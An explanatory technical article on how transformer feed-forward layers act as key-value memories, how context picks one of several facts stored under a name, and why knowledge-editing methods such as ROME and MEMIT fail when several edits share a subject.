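# How one key can yield several values in a transformer's feed-forward layer, and how context selects among them

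## The feed-forward layer as a memory, and what "several values" can mean

A transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. Researchers often describe the feed-forward layer as a memory in which an incoming pattern matches a key and the layer outputs the value that belongs to that key. This description fits the arithmetic closely, but it fits less well with how language models continue text. After the name "Marie Curie", a model can go on to "Warsaw", "physicist" or "the University of Paris", depending on the rest of the text. If the name acts as a key, it appears to have several values, although the layer computes only one output for each input.

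### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Pietro Mennea", for instance, can become "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Each token becomes a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and from there on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Layers add to this vector and never overwrite it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

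$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and those probabilities are its prediction of what comes next.

Attention gathers information from other positions. It computes a weight for each position it can attend to and adds up transformed copies of the vectors there, in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward layer (often "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) takes only the vector at one position as input, and it applies the same parameters at every position. Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the vector at "Curie" contains about "Marie" must have arrived through it.

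### Neurons as key-value pairs

The memory reading got its usual form from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant offsets, they write the layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights with $d_m$ rows each, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Row $i$ of $K$ and row $i$ of $V$ together make up one neuron. Written neuron by neuron, the same formula is

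$$m_i = f(x \cdot k_i), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i v_i$$

The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the neuron's key, and the function $f$ converts this match into a coefficient $m_i$. The layer multiplies each neuron's value $v_i$ by its coefficient and adds up the results. An older design, the "neural memory", uses almost the same formula but forces the coefficients to sum to one. An ordinary feed-forward layer doesn't have this constraint, so hundreds of neurons can have large coefficients at once without reducing each other's.

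Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model with $d = 1024$ and $d_m = 4096$, which gives 65,536 neurons. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and collected the 25 text passages that produced the largest coefficients for each one. Graduate students then looked for recurring patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the fifth layer fired both on text ending in the word "press" and on text about the news media.

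The values were harder to interpret. The team translated each one into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the passage that triggered the key most strongly. It almost never did in the lower layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing, but more than 96% of values still did not match the next word. By this measure, a neuron with "Marie Curie" as its key and "Warsaw" as its value would be unusual.

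Most of the layer's outputs are blends of several neurons' values, so the layer as a whole also behaves less like a lookup than the word "memory" suggests. On 4,000 passages, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active at a time. At every depth, in at least 68% of cases, the top token of the summed output matched none of the top tokens of the layer's individual neuron values.

Neurons remain a usable unit of analysis in newer models, though the evidence is somewhat weak. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into more readable parts. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, simple classifiers detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.876 from neurons and 0.879 from autoencoder features.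 But a model with random weights scored 0.837 on the same test, so these scores are weak evidence about either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it measures causal effects. It traces subject-verb agreement to a circuit of about a hundred neurons.

### Two meanings of "key"

Two years after the neuron-level account, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same word for something else. They wanted to change single facts in a model by altering one weight matrix, and for that purpose they treated the layer's second matrix as the memory. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, give the same definitions in current notation:

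$$k = \sigma(W_1 h), \qquad v = W_2 k$$

The input is now written $h$ and the non-linear function $\sigma$. $W_1$ is the old $K$ and $W_2$ the old $V$, with rows switched to columns. The key is now the full list of neuron coefficients that a particular input produces (4,096 numbers in the model above) rather than a set of weights, and the value is the layer's entire output. Meng and colleagues note that this departs from the per-neuron view, and that neither kind of key is related to the "keys" in attention.

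Both usages are current. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 paper on how models do sums, uses "key" for a vector belonging to each neuron, while Ye and colleagues use it for activations. To distinguish the two, we can call the weights of one neuron the *neuron key* and *neuron value*, and the layer's activation vector and output the *layer key* and *layer value*.

Whether one key can yield several values depends on which sense is meant. Each neuron key is paired with exactly one neuron value, whose direction is the same in every context but whose strength varies. The 3.6 patterns per key show the converse, that several kinds of input lead to one value.

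A layer key $k$ has only one value, $W_2 k$, because $W_2$ is a fixed matrix. Requiring the same layer key to produce two different outputs (a key collision) therefore has no exact solution. Many layer keys can share a value, however. In the model above, $W_2$ maps 4,096 numbers to 1,024, which leaves at least 3,072 independent directions in which the layer key can change without affecting the output.

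In newer models, the first step also includes a gate, a second set of input weights that rescales each neuron's coefficient. Liang and colleagues note that the relation $v = W_2 k$ still holds.

### The same input always gives the same output

A trained feed-forward layer is a deterministic function of the vector at one position. It stores nothing from earlier calls and takes no direct input from neighbouring positions, so if the same vector reaches the layer in two texts, the output is the same. When a chatbot gives different answers to a repeated question, the variation usually comes from randomly sampling each token after the last layer has run.

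The same name, though, need not produce the same vector. Meng and colleagues needed one layer key to represent a subject, but the activations at the end of the name shifted with the text before it, so they averaged them over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens. This variation is a nuisance for an editing method, but it is also one of the few places where context could influence selective recall.

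### What comes after the name arrives too late

Context that follows a name cannot affect what the model computes at the name. Left-to-right language models use causal masking, which sets the attention weight from any position to a later one to zero. In "Marie Curie was born in", the model computes the vector at "Curie" from "Marie" and "Curie" alone. If the ending were "worked as a", that vector would be the same at every layer, as would every layer key and layer value at that position. Later words therefore cannot influence whether a feed-forward layer there promotes "Warsaw" over "physicist".

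The mask can measurably reduce accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 left-to-right models four-option reading-comprehension questions, with the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last, a gap of 14.72 points. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed a gap of 0.02 points. Those models also differ in other ways, including how they were scored, so the interventions on the left-to-right models are stronger evidence. With the passage first, blocking attention from the options to the passage cut accuracy to 42.46%. With the passage last, transplanting option vectors from the passage-first version raised accuracy by 6 points. The task tests reading rather than recall of stored facts, but the mask works the same way in both.

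Word order can remove the restriction. In "The birthplace of Marie Curie is", attention can carry "birthplace" into the vector at "Curie" before the feed-forward layers process it, but it is unclear how much models do this. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) compared prompts that put the relation first ("The mother tongue of X is") with prompts that put the subject first ("X's mother tongue is"). It found no strong trend, except that retrieval paths ended in later layers in Llama but not in Qwen. Only a few of its prompts put the subject first, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

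Feed-forward layers at tokens after the name also contribute to recall. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject in GPT-2 XL's input, then restored internal states one at a time. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the name did much to recover the correct answer. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a similar test with one-token subjects, in which the effect grew at the token right after the subject. In the Curie sentence, that token would be "was", which begins to indicate the relation. At the final token, "in", attention can reach the whole prompt, so the feed-forward layers there can receive the subject and the relation together.

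### Several answers in one vector

One output can contain several answers because vectors add. Suppose "Warsaw", "physicist" and "University of Paris" each have their own direction, at right angles to the other two. The layer can write the sum of the three vectors, and a later component can measure any one of them with a dot product without interference from the others.

A space of 1,024 dimensions, however, has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks get around this limit through *superposition*, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are almost perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another. For example, if three features lie in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, each registers at minus half its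 strength along the directions of the other two. A non-linear function can remove small errors of this sort as long as few features are present at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models.

A *polysemantic neuron* is a neuron that fires for several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, and superposition is one possible cause of it, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains. For example, suppose a vector of two numbers represents two features that lie along the diagonals. Each number responds to both features, yet a 45-degree rotation separates them perfectly, and there are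 no more features than dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition and how much has other explanations.

Neither polysemanticity nor superposition explains selective recall. A polysemantic neuron links several inputs to one output direction, whereas in the Curie problem one name leads to several outputs. Superposition would explain how a vector can hold all the answers, but not how the model picks one.

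### Three routes to a selective answer

Given one output per input, context can still steer the answer in three ways:

- **Pack and filter.** At "Curie" the feed-forward layers write birthplace, profession and employer into the vector together, and a later component lets only "Warsaw" through once "was born in" has appeared.
- **Change the input.** In "The birthplace of Marie Curie is", attention adds "birthplace" to the vector at "Curie" before the lookup, so the layer receives a different input and can return a different value.
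- **Change the mix of neurons.** At the final "in", the combination of name and relation activates some neurons that "worked as a" would leave silent, and the sum of their values tilts towards "Warsaw".

The last two routes overlap. A layer activates a different mix of neurons only if its input has changed, so the third route describes, neuron by neuron, how a changed input takes effect. It deserves separate treatment because whether the difference comes from a few specialised neurons or from a shift across hundreds of them is a separate empirical question.

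In the first route, either attention or a feed-forward layer can act as the filter. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that attention usually extracts the answer. In the small trained transformers studied in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a feed-forward layer does this by choosing among answers that the subject's vector already holds.

A model can combine routes on a single question. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct club depends on the year. In all four models tested, the year altered the vector at the player's name, and it also reached the final position directly, where feed-forward layers turned it into a preference for the right club. Most queries used both routes.

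## What happens when one key is forced to hold two values

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained model without retraining it. Two of the best-known methods write new key-value pairs into feed-forward layers, and both compute the layer key at the last token of the subject's name. Updating a person's birthplace and employer together therefore creates a key collision, in which one key must produce two different values, and no exact solution exists. A short derivation predicts what the methods produce instead, and experiments on same-subject edits largely confirm it.

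### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

The older method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), comes from the same work in which Meng and colleagues defined the layer key. They hypothesised that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model receive a vector encoding the subject and output memorised properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the last token. An edit has three steps:

1. Take the subject's layer key $k$ at the last token of the name, averaged over random openings.
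2. Search for a layer value $v$. With all weights frozen, an optimiser adjusts the layer's output at that token until the model gives the new answer to a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". A second term in the objective keeps the predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change the layer's second matrix so that it maps $k$ to $v$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

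The relation affects only the second step. Two facts about one subject get different values, but they share a key when the relation follows the subject's name.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 96.7%, against 21.0% for ROME applied repeatedly. If $W_0$ is the layer's second matrix before the edit, the new matrix is

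$$W = W_0 + (V - W_0K)K^{\top}(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the layer keys of the facts in the batch, and the columns of $V$ are the values the editor wants. $V - W_0K$ is the gap between the wanted and current outputs. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and it penalises changes in directions common among those keys. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and does this calculation in each.

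MEMIT's definition of a valid batch excludes only contradictory edits with the same subject and relation, such as assigning Michael Jordan to both baseball and football. A new sport and a new employer for Jordan count as compatible, although the two edits share a key.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME imposes the new value as an exact constraint, $Wk = v$, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error. This difference determines how each method fails when keys collide.

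### The collision worked through

Suppose a MEMIT batch contains two facts about one subject. Both columns of $K$ are the same vector $k$, and the columns of $V$ are $v_1$ and $v_2$. Then $KK^{\top} = 2kk^{\top}$, and

$$(V - W_0K)K^{\top} = (v_1 + v_2 - 2W_0k)\,k^{\top}$$

The two targets now appear only as a sum, so the update no longer contains any information about which value belonged to which relation.

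The new output for $k$ depends on one more quantity, $q = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$. This is a positive number that is large when $k$ points in a direction ordinary text rarely uses, which makes the layer's response to $k$ cheap to change. Multiplying out shows that $(C + 2kk^{\top})C^{-1}k = (1 + 2q)k$. The inverse matrix in the update therefore turns $k$ into $C^{-1}k/(1+2q)$, and the result is

$$Wk = W_0k + \frac{q}{1+2q}\,(v_1 + v_2 - 2W_0k)$$

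As $q$ grows, the fraction approaches one half and the output approaches $(v_1+v_2)/2$, the average of the two targets.

For example, suppose the layer's output for $k$ starts at zero, with $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (0,1)$ and $q = 2$. The fraction is $2/5$ and the new output is $(0.4, 0.4)$. If the batch had contained only the first fact, the fraction would have been $q/(1+q)$ and the output $(0.67, 0)$. Sharing the key makes each fact 40% weaker than it would have been alone.

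The loss gets worse with more facts. For $n$ facts with one key and mean target $\bar v$, the same steps give

$$Wk = W_0k + \frac{nq}{1+nq}\,(\bar v - W_0k)$$

Larger batches bring the output closer to the mean, but each fact makes up a smaller share of that mean. With ten targets at right angles and $q$ still at 2, each fact has 0.095 of its intended strength.

Making the edits one after another changes the outcome. ROME's second edit forces $Wk = v_2$ exactly, which leaves nothing of $v_1$ at that key except what $v_2$ happens to contain. MEMIT's second edit overwrites the first only partly. Holding the two targets fixed, the example comes out as follows:

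| Procedure | Output for $k$ |
|---|---|
| ROME, first fact then second | (0, 1) |
| MEMIT, first fact then second | (0.22, 0.67) |
| MEMIT, both facts in one batch | (0.4, 0.4) |

In practice keys are often similar rather than identical. If ROME writes a first fact at $k_1$ and a second at $k_2$, the second edit shifts the output for $k_1$ by $\rho\,(v_2 - W_1k_2)$, where $W_1$ is the matrix after the first edit and

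$$\rho = \frac{k_2^{\top}C^{-1}k_1}{k_2^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}$$

This ratio is 1 for identical keys and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so damage should increase gradually with similarity.

### A hundred facts about John Smith

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) measured this effect in *MEMIT-Merge*. They took 100 Wikidata facts, each with a different relation, such as father or doctoral advisor, and replaced every subject with "John Smith". A control set kept the relations and answers but gave each fact a different subject name. On the John Smith set, MEMIT's success rate fell sharply with a batch of two facts and was below 50% with ten. On the control set, it hardly changed, even with batches of 100.

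The team also tested whether the distance between keys predicts success. In sentences such as "John Smith's father is Bob", the keys at "Smith" are identical whatever the relation, so their average distance is 0. In the form "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob", the relation comes first and the average distance rises to 10.5. With distinct names, it is about 26. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, batches with smaller distances had lower success rates, as expected from the algebra. Those batches also differed in wording or subject, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of distance.

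Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts one layer by gradient descent without choosing a key in advance, showed no comparable drop. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 0.67 when the facts shared a subject and 0.73 when the subjects were distinct. This is probably because gradient descent can also use the layer's keys at "father" or "is", which differ between facts, whereas MEMIT solves only for the key at the name. On this evidence, the severe loss comes from the editing method, not from feed-forward layers in general.

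### Later edits damage earlier ones

Earlier tests had mostly missed the problem because they rarely edited the same subject twice. The standard benchmark, CounterFact, has 1.1 facts per subject on average. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a denser benchmark, S²RKE, with 22,064 possible edits for 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. It covers 43 relations, and its subjects include people, buildings, organisations and places.

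They compared six editing methods on three models, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. In one condition all the edits concerned the same subject, and in the other each edit concerned a different subject. Only ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a close relative of MEMIT) did significantly worse with a shared subject. The other three methods were less effective overall, so their scores had less room to fall, and their stability is weaker support for the key-collision explanation than it might appear.

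A second experiment supports it better. Duan and colleagues made a series of edits and checked how well the first one survived. The first fact scored much lower when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one, which is the overwriting in the table above. They then used MEMIT to write pairs of facts into GPT-J and compared the layer keys. When both facts were about one subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1 (1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular), and the first fact was much less likely to survive than in pairs with different subjects. The same happened when both facts were in one batch.

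### One value for several relations

MEMIT's average is a poor solution partly because the method measures the wrong kind of error. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a later component reads the first coordinate to answer the first question and the second coordinate to answer the second. The output $(1,1)$ would then provide both answers at full strength. But its squared distance from each target is 1, for a total of 2, while the total for the average $(0.5, 0.5)$ is 1. Least squares yields the average because it counts the presence of the second fact as an error in the first.

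Dong and colleagues' remedy, MEMIT-Merge, removes this penalty. For each subject $s$, it searches for a single value that makes the model give all the new answers $o_j$ to their respective relations $r_j$:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v\,[\,o_j \mid s, r_j\,]$$

The objective specifies only the answers, so the optimiser can find a value like $(1,1)$. A single value like this can work by pack-and-filter, with attention as the filter.

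Success rates for batches of 100 facts show how far the remedy goes:

| Model | MEMIT, distinct subjects | MEMIT, same subject | MEMIT-Merge, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-J-6B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Merging nearly doubles the success rate or does better, with the same key and the same update formula. A conflict between separately computed values therefore explains a large part of the original failure. (Dong and colleagues also cite success above 90% in cases where MEMIT reaches about 50%, but that can only apply to smaller batches.)

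A substantial gap remains. The control set contains the same relations and answers but gives each its own subject, and MEMIT writes nearly all of them successfully. So the difficulty lies in making one vector serve a hundred facts. The optimiser may have failed to find a better vector, so the gap need not reflect a hard limit on what a vector can hold.

One obstacle is that an optimised value often promotes its answer too broadly. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL describe Lionel Messi as a native speaker of Chinese. The edited model then gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. In 58.9% of their test cases, the edit made the inserted answer more likely than the correct answer to an unrelated question about the same subject. If a value for "native language" also affects "club", a hundred such values in one vector will compete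 unless the optimiser finds directions that later layers use only for the right relation.

The joint values are also fragile. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, added random noise to optimised values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much each could tolerate before the edited answer became unreliable. The tolerable noise had an average length of 92.9 for values holding a single fact and 23.3 for joint values. Rewording the prompt as a question or an instruction shifted the layer's output by about 26.1, which is enough to lose the new answer when the value is joint.

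They attribute the fragility to conflicting gradients, the directions in which each fact would pull the value. But the gradients they measured for different relations were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.04 to 0.08. To a first approximation, a small step along one therefore leaves the other fact unchanged, which should help in storing both. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly perpendicular. The narrower tolerance is well measured, but "conflict" may be too strong a word for its cause.

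Their method, RoSE, improves on MEMIT-Merge without changing which token supplies the key. It optimises the joint value over several phrasings of each fact, and replaces $C$ with the identity matrix because $C^{-1}$ amplifies small differences between keys. On S²RKE facts queried through instructions, the success rate rose from 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge to 86.7% with RoSE on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 75.1% to 87.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. At least part of MEMIT-Merge's shortfall therefore came from how it calculates the edit. However, S²RKE has only about five facts per subject, so these results do not establish how well one value could work for a hundred. RoSE also needs all the facts about a subject at once, so they can't be added as they arrive.

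### Why editing results are weak evidence about storage

A feed-forward layer can support several facts under one name, despite MEMIT's failures. Unedited models already give both Curie's birthplace and her profession from one layer key at her name. Training never required that key to produce two different vectors, because the model as a whole only had to predict the next word and could use other layers and token positions to do so.

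A successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. They used causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore test behind ROME, to estimate which layers carried each fact, then edited the facts at various layers. If ROME worked by replacing a fact where it is stored, edits should succeed best at the layers where tracing located the fact. But the correlation between tracing results and edit success was near zero in most layers, and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in this model. ROME achieved above 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. After accounting for the choice of layer, tracing explained only another 0.1% of the variation in edit success.

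A similar result holds outside factual recall. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, that an earlier method had linked to truthful answers. Optimised edits to 16 of these heads made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning did, but edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. For five of 24 heads picked at random, editing that head alone was enough. The experiment concerns truthfulness and attention, so it isn't direct evidence about facts in feed-forward layers, but it shows that an optimiser can produce a behaviour from places that have no special role in it.

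These results undercut any inference from the key ROME uses to the key the model itself uses. ROME takes its key from the last token of the name because tracing identified that position and because the edits work, but neither fact shows that the model looks up "born in" and "worked as" with one subject-only key. The key at that token also shifts with the words before the name. Putting the relation before "John Smith" separated the keys by 10.5, about 40% of the distance between different people's names in the same sentence form. Liu and colleagues' measurements for RoSE suggest a similarly moderate shift. Keys for the same fact in declarative, question and instruction form had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, compared with roughly 0.04 for different subjects.

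### Putting the relation into the key

If the collision happens because the key leaves out the relation, an obvious remedy is to include it. In the 2024 work with the Messi example, Liu and colleagues moved the edit to a later layer, at the last token of the relation ("of" in "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of"). By that layer, attention has brought information about the subject to this token, so the layer key there reflects both subject and relation. After the language edit, the model's answer for Messi's club was still FC Barcelona. On GPT-2 XL, 78.5% of unrelated facts about the subject survived the edit, compared with 41.1% under ROME.

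The change introduced a different problem, in which an edit to one subject can spread to others. Prompts with the same relation but different subjects have similar keys at that token, so giving Messi a new native language can also change other people's. Without an extra constraint to separate subjects, facts about similar subjects stayed intact in only 35.1% of tests. The constraint raised this to 68.6%, still below ROME's 76.0%, but success on paraphrases fell from 96.4% to 71.5%.

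*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) keeps the edit at the subject but trains a module to split the subject's vector into two parts, one tied to the edited relation and one carrying the subject's other facts, so that an edit can change the first and preserve the second.

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, build the selection into the layer itself. To the ordinary output $Wh$, where $h$ is the layer key, they add a gated vector for each edit:

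$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i$$

The vector $u_i$ carries the new fact. The gate $g_i$ opens when $h$ matches an address learned from the full request, including both subject and relation, and is exactly zero otherwise. Each edit thus behaves much like an extra neuron whose key requires both the subject and the relation. Training includes prompts about the same subject with a different relation, as examples where the gate should stay closed.

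Training the addresses matters because the model's own vectors separate relations poorly. Li and colleagues matched each query against the right edit and 16 alternatives with the same subject but the wrong relation. Matching was correct 31.2% of the time with unprocessed activations and 85.8% with the learned addresses. The address also needs to include the subject. Without it, 632 edits shared only 179 distinct addresses, whereas using the full request gave each edit its own address.

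ALOE's gates, however, are too selective. After 839 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate opening was 0.860 for the original requests but only 0.057 for rephrasings. Across models and benchmarks, the success rate was at least 0.955 on the original wording but between 0.217 and 0.472 on rephrased requests. An address that distinguishes "birthplace" from "employer" must still match both "was born in" and "comes from", and ALOE mostly fails at this. As of November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still listed edits to different relations of one subject among the field's open problems.

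In some models, the relation reaches the subject's key without an editor's help. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studies models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text and whose attention runs in both directions, so a subject token can receive information from a relation that comes after it. In LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer copies the relation's wording into the vector at the subject, and the early feed-forward layers retrieve the fact from the combined vector. When subject tokens could attend only to the relation in that first layer, 84% of the layer's causal effect on the answer remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to the rest of the name. "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie worked as a" can thus produce different layer keys at "Curie" in such a model. The causal mask prevents this in a left-to-right model.

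## Several answers packed into one value and read out by attention

In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Curie" can't depend on the words that come after it, so the same vector must work for any question that might follow. In the pack-and-filter route, this vector holds many facts at once, and later components extract the one that fits the question.

The usual account comes from the 2023 study of recall by Geva and colleagues. Early feed-forward layers add facts about the subject at the last token of its name. Information about the relation travels to the final position, and attention heads there copy an answer from the subject's vector. Later work supports much of this account, but the copying is less selective than this account suggests.

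### Filling the subject's vector

To see what a vector contains, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output step to it, as if the last layer had already run, and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens. At the last token of "Joe Montana", the vector in layer 22 of GPT-J gave "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award", among others. They defined the *attributes rate* as the share of these 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Some of this information is already in the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer runs. In those vectors, the token of a name with the highest rate averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 28.6% in GPT-J.

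The rest comes mostly from feed-forward layers. Setting the early feed-forward outputs at that token to zero, ten layers at a time, lowered the attributes rate in layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%. Setting the early attention outputs to zero in the same way lowered it by less than 30%.

The measure is loose, since "Award" counts as an attribute of Montana without answering any question. It shows that feed-forward layers write much subject-related material at the name, but not that each answer has a separate place in that material. The pattern also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models but finds that factual associations are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models.

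### Carrying an answer to the last token

Geva and colleagues traced how information moves through the model with *attention knockout*. They stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of layers, then measured how far the probability of the model's answer dropped. They used about 1,200 questions per model that the model normally answered correctly. Blocking attention to the subject's name cut the probability by up to 60%, with the strongest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the peak in earlier layers. So the final position receives the relation before the subject's information, which is the order required if the relation determines what to fetch.

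They also counted an "extraction" whenever the output of an attention layer, converted to tokens on its own, ranked the model's eventual answer first. In GPT-2 this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of questions, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than pass on whatever is most prominent there. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since replacing the subject's vectors with early-layer versions reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

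Attention heads may supply part of the answer themselves. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In those cases, the subject's vector may serve partly to cue an association stored in the head, and less to carry the finished answer.

A training experiment shows how much recall depends on attention between the answer and the name. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer model on invented biographies that gave each person six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The model went through a long plateau in which it did no better than guessing from overall frequencies, while attention from the answer's position to the name grew. When they trained a new model from scratch but imposed the attention patterns of a trained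 one, the plateau disappeared. They argue that errors on the answer can correct what the model computes at the name only once attention connects the two. The experiment doesn't show how the model picks one attribute out of six.

### Reading one answer from a sum

The linear algebra shows what attention would need to do to pick cleanly. Suppose the vector at the end of the name is a sum of attributes,

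$$s = \sum_j c_j a_j$$

where $a_j$ is a direction of length one and $c_j$ the strength of attribute $j$. Leaving out normalisation, an attention head $h$ at the final position takes $\alpha_h M_h s$ from this vector. The attention weight $\alpha_h$ depends on the context. The matrix $M_h$ is fixed after training, so a head can read more or less strongly, but it can't switch from reading birthplaces to reading professions.

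A head that reads birthplaces could have the matrix $M_h = \sum_i o_i a_i^{\top}$, where $i$ runs over possible birthplaces and $o_i$ is the direction that raises the score of city $i$ in the output. City $i$ then receives the amount

$$a_i \cdot s = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference from the other facts, which is zero if all the directions are perpendicular. For example, suppose $s$ contains "born in Warsaw" and "worked at the University of Paris", both at strength 1, and the second has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction for "born in Paris". The head then raises Warsaw by 1 and Paris by 0.3, so Warsaw is still ahead, but by 0.7 instead of 1.

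Random overlaps do little harm in a large space. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/64. A hundred attributes of strength 1 produce errors of around $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. The largest of 50,000 such errors, one for each token in the vocabulary, would be about 0.7, which is still below the correct answer's score of 1. By this estimate, the merged edit values that had to serve a hundred facts did not obviously lack space. But the facts in a real model are not random, and related ones are likely to overlap more.

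Adding up the heads gives the total readout for a relation $r$:

$$\sum_h \alpha_h(r)\, M_h s = M_r s$$

Each relation can therefore have its own linear map $M_r$, built from the same fixed matrices in different proportions. When the question is about a birthplace, the weights of the profession and employer heads must fall close to zero for only the birthplace to be selected, because any head whose weight stays high outputs its fact regardless of the question.

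### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single map per relation can stand in for the model's own processing. They treated everything between the subject's vector $s$ in a middle layer and the final vector $o$ as one function, and approximated it by

$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

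$W_r$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. The team averaged it over eight example subjects and computed the constant $b_r$ from the same examples. The factor $\beta$ (2.25 in GPT-J) corrects for the Jacobian's tendency to underestimate the size of changes.

They fitted maps for 47 relations in GPT-J and tested them on subjects for which the model knew the answer. For almost half of the relations, the map's top token matched the model's more than 60% of the time. Maps applied to the initial token vectors did much worse, which again suggests that enrichment matters. The linear methods they tried failed on some relations. None got above 6% on company CEOs, although GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies.

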